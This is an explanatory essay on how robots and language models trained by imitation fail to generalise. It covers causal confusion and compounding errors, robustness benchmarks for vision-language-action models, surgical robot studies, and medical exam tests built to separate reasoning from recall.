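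The wrong rule can match the driver closely in recordings. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second, and the driver brakes three times a minute for two seconds each time. The brake light comes on one frame after she presses the pedal and goes out one frame after she releases it. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on differs from her in two frames per braking, or six of the 600 frames in a minute, so it matches her 99% of the time. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. Testing the policy on held-out recordings wouldn't expose the mistake, because the light follows braking in those too.

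Imitation training estimates P(brake | light on), the chance that the driver is braking in a frame where the light is on, which is 95% in this example. A safe policy depends instead on P(brake | do(light on)), the chance that she would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand. That is only 10%, the same as in any other frame. A policy that can see the dashboard does worse than one that has to find its cues on the road, because it can rely on the light, which is an easier cue and predicts her actions better.

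De Haan's team produced the same effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The policy that saw this number predicted held-back demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which some policies saw where the car had recently been:

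| | Without past positions | With past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Collisions | 3.4 | 6.5 |

The collision counts varied a lot, so the other differences are more reliable. Nobody checked which cue the worse policy was using, but past positions show what the car was just doing, and in most frames the driver keeps doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of causal confusion in which a policy learns to repeat its last action. Such a policy might match a driver almost perfectly while she waits at a red light, then stay stopped when the light turns green.

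De Haan and colleagues' proposed remedy is to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions. If the only inputs are the brake light and a pedestrian, there are four hypotheses, because each input either matters or doesn't. The team trains a single network to act under all four by hiding a random selection of inputs at each training step and indicating to the network which ones are missing. To compare the hypotheses, the team can let the network drive under different ones and add up the reward each earns, or ask the expert what she would do in situations where they lead to the most disagreement about how to act. The hypothesis that only the light matters is ruled out because a network that acts on the light alone will hit the pedestrian.

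With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ hypotheses, or more than a billion for the 30 numbers that described each Pong image. The researchers therefore assumed that each input adds to or subtracts from the score separately, which let them estimate the best combination from far fewer trials. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. In Pong, the method correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. But asking the expert didn't work on the video games, and the researchers tested the remedy only on simplified problems to which they had added the false cue themselves.

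Both versions of the remedy use information from outside the demonstrations, either from a reward or from a live expert. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both by varying the conditions in which a demonstration starts. They tested this on two small simulated control problems. In the driving case, an instructor might switch the brake light on before the drive begins and see whether the driver brakes.

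### What a 1% error rate can cost

A policy that relies on the right cues will still make occasional mistakes. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage these could do. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the policy is in situations like those in the demonstrations, and let *T* be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy somewhere the expert never went, and it gets every later step wrong as well. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Since the chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε, the expected loss is at most

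ε[*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

This is never more than ε*T*², and it grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

A policy with a 1% error rate per step has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses 37 steps on average. (The formula gives a higher limit, 50.5, because it doesn't account for the chance that an earlier mistake has already happened.) A policy that recovers immediately loses only one step on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly triples the average loss for the policy that can't recover, to about 114 steps.

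Mistakes are easier to recover from in many tasks, since a robot that misses a cup can often try again. But the taxi network trained on shortest routes came close to the worst case, because a single forced turn usually ruined its trip.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
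2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat.

With DAgger, the policy learns from the situations that its own mistakes produce. If its error rate in those situations is 1%, it makes about one mistake in 100 steps and two in 200. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, as long as the expert could recover from each mistake. DAgger can also correct the brake-light policy. When the car rolls towards a pedestrian and its brake light is off, the expert says to brake, so the light no longer predicts her choice.

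Collecting those answers takes a lot of work. To match the results of de Haan's method, DAgger needed hundreds of them on one simple control task and tens of thousands on another. Collecting them can also be dangerous, because somebody has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes. A simulator makes this easier for a car than for a surgical robot.

Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable. Ross and Bagnell's formula holds ε fixed as tasks get longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples to learn from. If the expert follows one rule at every step and the network can represent it, demonstrations that are twice as long can halve the error rate per step. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the task then stays about the same, and the expected loss grows only in proportion to *T*. Rohatgi and colleagues restate this guarantee. Neither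 the guarantee nor Ross and Bagnell's formula can predict what the robot will do if somebody moves the cup to a part of the table where it never stood in training.

### Reaching for where the bottle used to be

Many household robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models are built on a network pretrained on images and text. Developers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time, on test tasks that are the same as the training tasks apart from differences in position too small to notice.

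Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the tasks more substantially. They told a robot to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, but replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup. The robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still fetched the dressing.

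Beyond these individual examples, the team measured success rates for three models. The rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero when the team moved objects by more than 0.2 simulator units. π0.5, a larger successor to π0 with more varied training data, kept some of its ability up to about 0.4 units. In the group of tasks that vary the goal, it still succeeded 38% of the time after objects were moved, while the other two never did. The researchers ran 50 trials of each of the ten tasks in a group, so bad luck can't explain the zeros.

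Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested more models and more kinds of change. These are the success rates for five of them:

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | New background | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
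| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 34.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 67.7% | 70.3% |

Some of the camera changes were large, although Fei's team calls these changes modest. The camera could be up to twice as far away, or moved a long way around the scene. Training on a kitchen from only one angle doesn't require a policy to learn what the kitchen looks like from another. The failures caused by a new starting pose are harder to excuse, because the objects and the camera stayed where they were.

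Moving objects did less harm here than in *LIBERO-PRO*, partly because the last column combines two changes. Several models were barely affected when the team added unfamiliar objects to the scene, but did much worse when the object they had to pick up was somewhere else. These models could ignore distractions, but they seem to have learned where the target usually was as well as what it looked like.

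The scores for reworded instructions are misleadingly good. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, and much worse only on the group with the longest tasks. They then told the models to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots they watched still tended to go for the soup. If a scene came with only one task in training, the policy could predict the expert's movements from the picture alone and ignore the instruction. This is the same kind of mistake as relying on the brake light. However, Zhou and colleagues report that small changes of wording could also hurt the models badly, which shouldn't happen to a policy that ignores language.

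Some of these models were adjusting their movements to what they saw up close, rather than simply replaying stored ones. When Fei's team blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. But when the team blacked out only the main camera and left the one on the robot's wrist working, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

The team also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes. Its overall score on the altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Varied training data helped, as it did for the taxi networks, but this model had already seen moved cameras in training. It still scored only 30.3% with a new starting pose.

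### Showing the robot the wrong video

Some tasks require a robot to repeat the expert's exact path and others only to reach the same result, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested how far robots can get from one to the other. A robot receives a video of a person doing a task, then has to do it in a scene that differs from the video to one of four degrees:

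- **Same scene:** copying the person's movements would work.
- **New layout:** the cup is on the other side of the table.
- **New object of the same kind:** a glass teapot replaces a ceramic one.
- **New kind of object:** the person hammers in a nail, but the robot has only a stone.

The researchers first checked whether the policies used the video at all. They kept the scene the same but showed the robot a video of a different task, such as grinding food instead of stirring with a spoon. A policy that had memorised which movements went with which scene would carry on and complete the original task. These are the success rates on the original task, in simulation:

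| Policy | Correct video | Video of a similar task |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 81% | 31% |
| XSkill | 79% | 31% |
| π0.5 | 73% | 15% |
| Diffusion Policy | 67% | 3% |

(π0.5 can't take a video as its instruction, so it received a detailed written description instead.) A large fall is a good sign here, because it means the policy depended on what it was shown. This is the opposite of what happened when Fei's team deleted the instruction for OpenVLA-OFT. ACT still completed the original task in 30% of trials even with a video of an unrelated task, so the scene alone must sometimes have been enough. The test doesn't show whether the robots tried to do what the new video showed or were merely confused by it.

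On real robots, the team tested four policies on tasks outside the main training set, after fine-tuning them on ten robot demonstrations of each task. The average success rate was 42% both in the same scene and with a new layout, 39% with a new object of the same kind, and 29% with a new kind of object. Most of the final drop came from XSkill, the best of the four, which fell from 56% to 29%, while ACT scored 33% in both cases. On tasks from the main training set, the average fell from 54% with a new object of the same kind to 39% with a new kind of object. XSkill lost only six points there, so most of that drop came from the other three policies. New kinds of object caused no such drop in simulation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of simulated objects, because a robot could often handle the new ones in much the same way as the old ones.

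The robots mostly failed without demonstrations of the new task. In simulation, no policy succeeded more than 13% of the time. On real robots, XSkill succeeded 29% of the time and π0.5 about 4%.

### What newer robots can handle

Imitation training does not always lead to the collapses seen on LIBERO. On the full set of altered tasks in *LIBERO-Plus*, π0 succeeded 53.6% of the time. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5 on the same benchmark and 87.8% for its own policy. Broader training probably explains part of the improvement from π0 to π0.5, although the two models differ in other ways. Broader training can't be essential, because the policy in *ΔWAM* did slightly better without large-scale pretraining on robot data.

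That policy learned from the standard LIBERO demonstrations, without the extra varied scenes that Fei's team used, so its results are better evidence of generalisation. It succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in a new pose, the change that had reduced π0 to 6.6%, and 94.1% of the time against new backgrounds. It also scored 91.2% with reworded instructions, but given the experiment with deleted instructions, a high score of this kind doesn't show that a policy follows language. Telling the robot to fetch a different object from the same scene is a better test.

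*ΔWAM* reports that moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) recommends checking the score for each kind of change separately, because a policy may cope with new colours and wording but be unable to find an object that has moved. An artery in an unusual place is more like a rearranged table than a new background, so a surgical policy's average score across many kinds of change would be a poor guide to how it would handle that artery.

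More varied experience also makes new tasks quicker to learn. In *The Imitator Game*, a model called GR00T learned new simulated tasks from ten demonstrations each. It succeeded 67% of the time if it had first trained on the study's other tasks, and 21% if it hadn't. On real robots, XSkill's success rate on tasks it had no robot demonstrations of rose from 24% to 33% as the number of training tasks grew from 15 to 45. π0.5's success rate stayed at about 4%, even though its written descriptions stated the purpose of each task.

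## A surgical robot trained on demonstrations

A surgical robot can't undo a cut, so it has less room for error than a household robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues reported in *SRT-H* (July 2025) that a robot trained by imitation had clipped and cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. Surgeons have to close both before they remove a gallbladder. The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, none of which had appeared in its training data.

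In *A robot might perform your next surgery*, Musto quotes one of the researchers, Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, who called the work a move towards "robots that truly understand surgical procedures". The trials were ex vivo, on organs removed from animals, although Musto describes the robot as operating on a lifelike patient. A later study from the same laboratory gives a better idea of how such robots perform when the anatomy changes.

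### One network gives instructions and another moves the arms

SRT-H stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. It controls a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally operate by hand from a console. According to the news article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, its two networks work together as follows:

1. Every three seconds, the first network, the planner, receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that shows the surgical site. It outputs the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also outputs a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs correcting.
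2. If the flag is "no", the second network receives the task. If it is "yes", it receives the correction instead.
3. The second network combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists, and produces about two seconds of movement.

The procedure has 17 tasks. The robot grips the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same to the right tube. After each clip or cut, it returns to its starting position. People load the clips and change the tools, as a nurse would.

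This is only one phase of the operation. Somebody has to dissect the tissue first to expose the tubes and free the gallbladder from the liver afterwards. In a preliminary comparison on the same tissue, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

### What the robot had to know

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists about 18,000 demonstrations, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives roughly 16,000. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the paper that published the dataset, reports 18,343 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, totaling about 20 hours. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also gives a shorter total of 17 hours, so the team may have trained SRT-H on only part of the dataset it later published.

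Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded these demonstrations. Neither was a clinician, and one of them recorded 94% of the demonstrations. SRT-H therefore learned mostly from one person's technique. This may have made the demonstrations easier to imitate, but it gave them little variety.

The dataset also leaves out the most obvious kinds of unusual anatomy. Hansen's team excluded about 10% of the gallbladders, including those whose artery branched or crossed the duct. If Kim and colleagues chose the eight test gallbladders in the same way, the robot earned its perfect score on organs that were new to it but had none of these variations.

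In the task labels, the duct and the artery are the "left tube" and the "right tube", because the duct is typically on the left. Since the robot puts three clips on each tube and then cuts it, it could complete all 17 tasks without telling the duct from the artery. Mixing up the two would do little harm here, but if one crossed the other, "left" and "right" would no longer describe them correctly.

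Eight successes rule out the simplest kind of copying, which is replaying one stored sequence of movements. Gallbladders differ in shape and the position of the tubes varies, so a robot that did this would probably have missed the tubes at least once. SRT-H must have adjusted its movements to what its cameras showed. However, eight trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, even for ordinary gallbladders.

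The project page also shows the robot working on tissue stained with red dye to imitate blood, although nothing in its training data looked like this. This is some evidence that it wasn't relying on the tissue's usual colour. But the dye didn't change the positions of the tubes, and the household robots in LIBERO-Plus often coped with a new background while failing when the camera or the arm started in a different position. Success with the dye is therefore little evidence of how SRT-H would handle tubes in unusual positions.

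### Correcting mistakes that people had staged

The more impressive evidence is that SRT-H corrected its own mistakes. In one video, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to one. In others, the clip applier overshoots a tube or the gripper misses the gallbladder, and the robot tries again.

People had shown the robot how to do this. The demonstrators deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, for instance by missing a grasp, and recorded how to recover. These recoveries make up 5,155 (28%) of the demonstrations in the dataset. During training, the correction flag was on for these recordings and off for the rest, so the planner learned when to issue a correction in much the same way it learned when to place a clip.

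Like DAgger, staged recoveries help stop errors from compounding. They also make self-correction weaker evidence of understanding. If a robot had never been shown a recovery, but noticed it was about to clip both tubes and backed off, it would seem to have some grasp of the goal. SRT-H could do the same by recognising a position that resembled a staged mistake and repeating the correction demonstrated for it.

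Still, the mistakes happened on new organs, so the planner wasn't just looking up an image. The corrections are also fairly general. An instruction to move the left gripper closer could help with many errors, including some that nobody staged. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner chose the right one of 18 possible corrections 70% of the time, far more often than it would by guessing, and set the flag correctly 95% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, that would mean about one wrong flag a minute, but the planner soon gets another chance to correct it.

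Researchers could test how far this ability extends by staging a kind of error that no demonstration included, such as a clip slipping off a tube. A robot that tracked the clip's purpose should replace it before cutting, while one that had only learned to correct its own position might cut anyway.

Kim's team tested SRT-H without corrective instructions, without wrist cameras, without the planner's later DAgger-based training, and with one network instead of two. The team compared these versions on success, speed and recovery, and concludes on the project page that the two-level design makes the robot better at recovering from bad positions. These tests help explain why the robot works, but they don't show whether it tracks the anatomy, because removing a planner that only matched images to familiar corrections would also hurt performance.

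### From plastic tubes to switched anatomy

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), from Krieger's laboratory, reports a more demanding test. It examined whether videos of surgery could help a robot that had practised only on a phantom, an artificial model of an organ. A robot can record its own movements exactly while practising on a phantom, but phantoms don't look much like real tissue. Surgical videos show real tissue but usually lack a record of the robot's movements.

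The researchers estimated the missing movements. A program adjusted a 3D model of the instrument until it matched the instrument in each frame, then worked out how far it had moved since the previous frame. For the scissors, the estimated position was wrong by 9.5 mm on average. That is a large error next to a small tube, but training used only the movement between frames, so any constant part of the error would cancel out. Chen's team also gave the videos half the weight of the phantom demonstrations in the training objective:

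total loss = phantom loss + 0.5 × video loss.

In the main test, a person had already put three clips on one tube, and the robot had to cut that tube without damaging anything else. A trial failed if it took more than 40 seconds or if the researchers had to stop the robot because it was likely to damage the tissue. The robot tried the cut on a phantom, on normal pig tissue, and on abnormal tissue in which the duct and artery were switched or not fully dissected.

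The team tested three policies. ACT starts without any pretraining, π0 has general robot pretraining, and GR00T-H has already trained on a large collection of medical robot data. Each learned from 700 phantom demonstrations, either alone or with 700 video clips. These are the successes out of 20:

| Policy and training | Phantom | Normal tissue | Abnormal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, phantom only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
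| ACT, with video | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| π0, phantom only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π0, with video | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| GR00T-H, phantom only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| GR00T-H, with video | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Without video, the three policies together succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts on the phantom but only 7 of 60 on normal tissue. Much of what they had learned must have depended on how the phantom looked. GR00T-H did hardly better than ACT on tissue, despite its earlier training on surgery. Fine-tuning on phantoms may have weakened what it had learned before, as it weakened the orbit network's record of speed and distance.

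Adding video raised the total on normal tissue from 7 to 32. The video came from the *ImitateCholec* recordings of pig gallbladders, so the policies had now seen this kind of tissue. The abnormal tissue is a better test of generalisation because the recordings contained no crossed or branching vessels and usually showed the duct on the left. The total on abnormal tissue rose from 10 to 24, an improvement that chance alone would produce only about one time in a hundred.

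With video, the three policies succeeded in 24 of 60 trials on abnormal tissue and 32 of 60 on normal tissue. If the two kinds of tissue were equally difficult, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The results are compatible with anything from no drop in success rate on abnormal tissue to a drop of about 30 percentage points. The policies were tested in turn on the same arrangements of tissue, so the trials are not fully independent.

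This study therefore doesn't establish whether a surgical robot would fail on switched anatomy. Even on normal tissue, the best policy failed 6 times out of 20. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these success rates could be much better and that more trials would give firmer results.

### Which tube, and how far away?

The abnormal cases combine two problems. Switching the duct and artery would mislead a policy that had learned to cut the tube on the left. Incomplete dissection makes either tube harder to see. The study doesn't give separate scores for the two, so the 24 successes don't show how often the robot succeeded when the tubes were switched.

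A policy could succeed on switched anatomy by looking for the tube with three clips, without recognising the duct. This cue is reasonable, since a surgeon wants the robot to cut the clipped tube. But a robot that relies on it will cut the wrong tube if someone has clipped that tube by mistake.

In the trials on tissue, Chen's team saw that policies trained only on phantoms often misjudged the target's position or distance, and some approached the wrong tube. These errors became less frequent with video, which is what we would expect if the policies had become better at recognising the target. The team reports this pattern as an impression from watching the trials and doesn't count the failures of each kind.

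A robot can identify the right tube and still misjudge its distance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, found this problem in the simpler task of finding and grasping a trailing surgical thread. Four policies trained on 160 demonstrations succeeded between 50% and 75% of the time, and depth errors were the most common cause of failure. More demonstrations reduced aimless movements but did not eliminate the depth errors. Removing either of the robot's two cameras made all four policies worse, and the side camera was especially important for judging depth. Fixing such errors may therefore require better camera views rather than a better understanding of surgery.

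### More practice on the phantom

Chen and colleagues also considered whether the videos had helped simply by giving the policies more examples. They tested this with another task, in which the robot had to pick up a surgical needle. The needle lay on the pad used in training, on pig liver and gallbladder, or on chicken breast with fake blood. These are the successes out of 60 for the three policies combined:

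| Training data | Practice pad | Pig tissue | Chicken with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 phantom demonstrations | 48 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 phantom demonstrations | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 500 phantom demonstrations and 500 videos, all video movements set to zero | 43 | 11 | 9 |
| 500 phantom demonstrations and 500 videos with estimated movements | 44 | 25 | 12 |

Doubling the phantom demonstrations did not improve performance on tissue and may have worsened it, although the fall from 11 to 5 could be chance. Adding the same number of demonstrations on real tissue helped much more. The taxi networks also benefited more from varied routes than from extra routes of the same kind.

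The version with all the video movements set to zero was meant to test whether seeing tissue was enough by itself. It did little better than phantom training alone, and Chen's team concludes that the estimated movements were important. But a movement of zero still trains a policy to hold still, so these policies may have learned to stop moving whenever they saw real tissue. A fairer test would train the visual part of the network on the videos without teaching it any movement.

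The team also gave the policies the needle's position and direction, estimated from the first image. This raised the success rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points on pig tissue and 12.5 on chicken, so part of the difficulty was finding the needle rather than handling it. Even with this help, policies trained on video did better on tissue than those that weren't.

### A larger model that still can't reliably sew

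Another response to these failures is to train on much more surgery. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 780 hours of video and movement data from 20 types of medical robot, with contributions from more than 50 institutions. Nearly two thirds of it came from operations on people. They trained GR00T-H on the surgical part of the data, starting from a general robot model made by NVIDIA.

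Nelson and colleagues describe current surgical models as "fragile" because they fail when a procedure varies and struggle to transfer what they have learned to other tasks. Krieger, who said that surgical robots were beginning to understand procedures, is also a senior author on this paper.

GR00T-H was tested on suturing, which is harder in some ways than what SRT-H did. *SutureBot* (2025), which describes the benchmark used, calls SRT-H's tasks "notably less-dexterous". The robot had to pick up a needle, pass it from one gripper to the other, push it through a silicone pad, pull it out and tie a knot. GR00T-H completed the whole sequence in 5 of 20 trials. The other three policies, including ACT and the original NVIDIA model, never completed it. GR00T-H passed the needle between grippers in all 20 trials but got it through the pad in only 12.

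GR00T-H also had the highest success rate when the researchers changed the wound and the lighting. Averaged over three parts of the task, its success rate fell from about 73% in the usual conditions to 54%. ACT fell from about 50% to 5%, and the original NVIDIA model fell from about 37% to 30%. Broad training on surgery probably explains why GR00T-H did best in both conditions. But the NVIDIA model didn't have that training and still declined less than ACT, so general pretraining may also make a policy more robust to visual changes.

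Nelson's team divided suturing on pork belly into 29 steps and tested GR00T-H ten times on each. It succeeded 64% of the time on average. It picked up the needle and tied the knots every time, but the two steps that involved cutting the thread succeeded in only 2 and 3 of the 10 trials.

With an average success rate of 64% per step, the robot would complete all 29 steps of a suture less than once in 400,000 attempts if success on each step were independent and it never recovered from a failure. Retrying failed steps would greatly improve those odds, which is why SRT-H's recovery demonstrations are so useful. Nelson and colleagues add that GR00T-H has no way to detect or respond to events such as tissue tearing or a patient moving. They tested it only on phantoms and dead tissue, so its performance on living tissue, which bleeds and moves, is unknown.

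### When agreeing with surgeons counts as success

*When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning* (Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation learning with reinforcement learning on 50 videos of gallbladder operations. Reinforcement learning might seem a better way to prepare a robot for cases that no expert has demonstrated. The models had to predict what the surgeon would do next, not control a robot. Each prediction named an instrument, an action and a target, such as scissors cutting the cystic duct.

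The researchers scored the predictions on a measure where 100% is perfect. When predicting ten seconds ahead, the model trained by imitation scored 29.2%, and one that combined imitation with inverse reinforcement learning scored 28.1%. A version trained by reinforcement learning directly on the videos scored 15.9%, and one trained inside a learned simulation scored 3.1%.

But the scoring favoured imitation. If the surgeon cut the duct and a model predicted that the surgeon would place another clip first, the prediction counted as wrong, even if doing so would have been equally safe. Boels and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a measure based on patients' outcomes might favour reinforcement learning.

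The reinforcement learning systems were also at a disadvantage during training. The videos contained no information about how the patients fared, so the systems were rewarded mainly for resembling the surgeon's actions, which meant they were learning to imitate less directly. Direct imitation was better at predicting what surgeons did in ordinary operations, but the comparison can't show which method would work better when a patient needs something different.

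Agreement with experts has the same weakness when used to test understanding, because imitation training optimises for agreement. It is also hard to measure when no expert has been recorded dealing with a similar case. In the test with switched tubes, Chen and colleagues instead checked whether the robot had cut the intended tube and left the other tissue unharmed.

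## Medical exam questions with the familiar answer removed

A language model taking a medical exam chooses from a list that includes the right answer, whereas a surgical robot has to find the right tube itself. Leading models do very well on such exams. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 100 questions from MedQA, a standard collection of medical exam questions, and it answered 93 correctly. It may have answered some correctly because its training text included them. One of its seven errors suggests some reliance on familiar patterns. In a case of a newborn vomiting bile, the model focused on the classic picture of a blocked duodenum and had trouble accounting for details that didn't fit.

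Researchers have tried to separate reasoning from recognition by altering exam questions, much as others altered school maths problems.

### None of the other answers

*None of the Others* (Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the right answer to a multiple-choice question with an option saying that none of the others is correct. This change works on any multiple-choice test. Someone who works out the answer should notice that it's missing, while those who only remember it won't find it among the options.

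Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to 100 MedQA questions. In one of them, the right answer had been "Reassurance". A clinician then checked that "None of the other answers" really was correct in each altered question. This check was necessary because exam questions often ask for the best next step, and once that option has gone, the second-best one may be a reasonable choice. Only 68 questions passed. Six models answered both versions of these questions, writing out their reasoning before choosing:

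| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

(The paper's running text gives three of the drops to the wrong models. The figures above come from its results table, where each drop matches the scores.)

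DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the least accuracy. Llama lost almost half of its correct answers. Bedi and colleagues conclude that these models are more brittle than their exam scores suggest, and that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in a clinic, where doctors often see unfamiliar cases.

Chance can't explain the larger drops, but it might explain DeepSeek-R1's, which was a net loss of only six questions. If six answers changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, an exact test gives a probability of about 0.03 that a difference this large would arise by chance. If seven changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the probability is 0.07. The paper's confidence intervals don't resolve this, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a set of 74 questions instead of 68.

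### What else could lower the scores

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that really reasons should do equally well on both. That would be true of someone who worked out the answer before looking at the options. But many people compare the options, and picking the best of several is easier than being sure that all of them are wrong.

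Suppose a student almost always ranks the right answer above three wrong ones, but can rule out a wrong answer on its own only 90% of the time. She will get nearly all the original questions right. When the right answer is removed, she has to rule out all three remaining answers, which she will manage about 73% of the time (0.9³). Her score falls by about a quarter even though she hasn't memorised anything.

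Language models have read many exam questions and may also have learned to treat "none of the above" as filler, as students often do. A model might correctly work out that a patient only needs reassurance, fail to find that option, and pick the closest one because it assumes the examiner included the right answer. The models' written reasoning could show how often this happened, but the study reports only whether their answers were correct.

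The test could also overstate a model's understanding. "None of the other answers" is correct in all 68 altered questions, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. The two reasoning models may have done better partly because they had a stronger general tendency to choose it. A fairer test would include questions in which this option replaced a wrong answer, leaving the original answer correct.

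Nobody gave the altered questions to doctors, so we can't tell whether a drop of 9 or 16 percentage points is unusual. A drop of 38 points is harder to explain by the format alone. In any case, the models' accuracy depended heavily on which answers were listed, and there is no list of answers to choose from when treating real patients.

### A patient without a brain

People, too, often keep using a familiar method when they should try another. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins described it in 1942, using puzzles about measuring water with three jars, A, B and C. After several puzzles that require the formula B − A − 2C, a person might get jars that hold 23, 49 and 3 units and have to measure out 20. The formula works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, and many people use it without noticing that 23 − 3 is enough.

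*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 exam questions written to provoke this effect in language models. Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that overrides it. Others give a test result just past the usual threshold for treatment and a reason that threshold doesn't apply to the patient. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information before acting. Three physicians reviewed the questions, and the team kept those that at least two of them thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer.

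In one question, a lethargic patient is taking anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting. Medical texts often link these drugs to bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. The intended answer is to ask about the patient's history before considering treatment, because the lethargy may be nothing new. GPT-4o still suggested a possible bleed, citing the patient's abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), even though nobody without a brain could have a normal one.

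GPT-4o's answer here could be defended on a technicality, because a living patient must have at least a brainstem, and blood vessels in the membranes that line the skull can also bleed. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In a question about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, the reasoning model o1 suggested using the forehead, with a special cuff that doesn't exist. When asked what to do first for a patient who appears to be unconscious, GPT-4o missed the obvious answer of trying to wake them.

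Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50%, o1 scored 48%, and most of the other models scored lower. Some models built for medicine scored close to zero because their answers were off topic.

This study compared models with physicians, which the none-of-the-others test did not. But it included only five physicians, and the two-hour limit gave them only 72 seconds per question. Because Kim and colleagues designed the questions around a suspected weakness of language models, the 14-point gap is weak evidence of how models and physicians would compare on ordinary patients. The researchers acknowledge that real patients are unlikely to resemble the ones in their questions, and that they haven't yet shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. They could test this by asking each question with and without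 the misleading cue.

### Consistent but wrong

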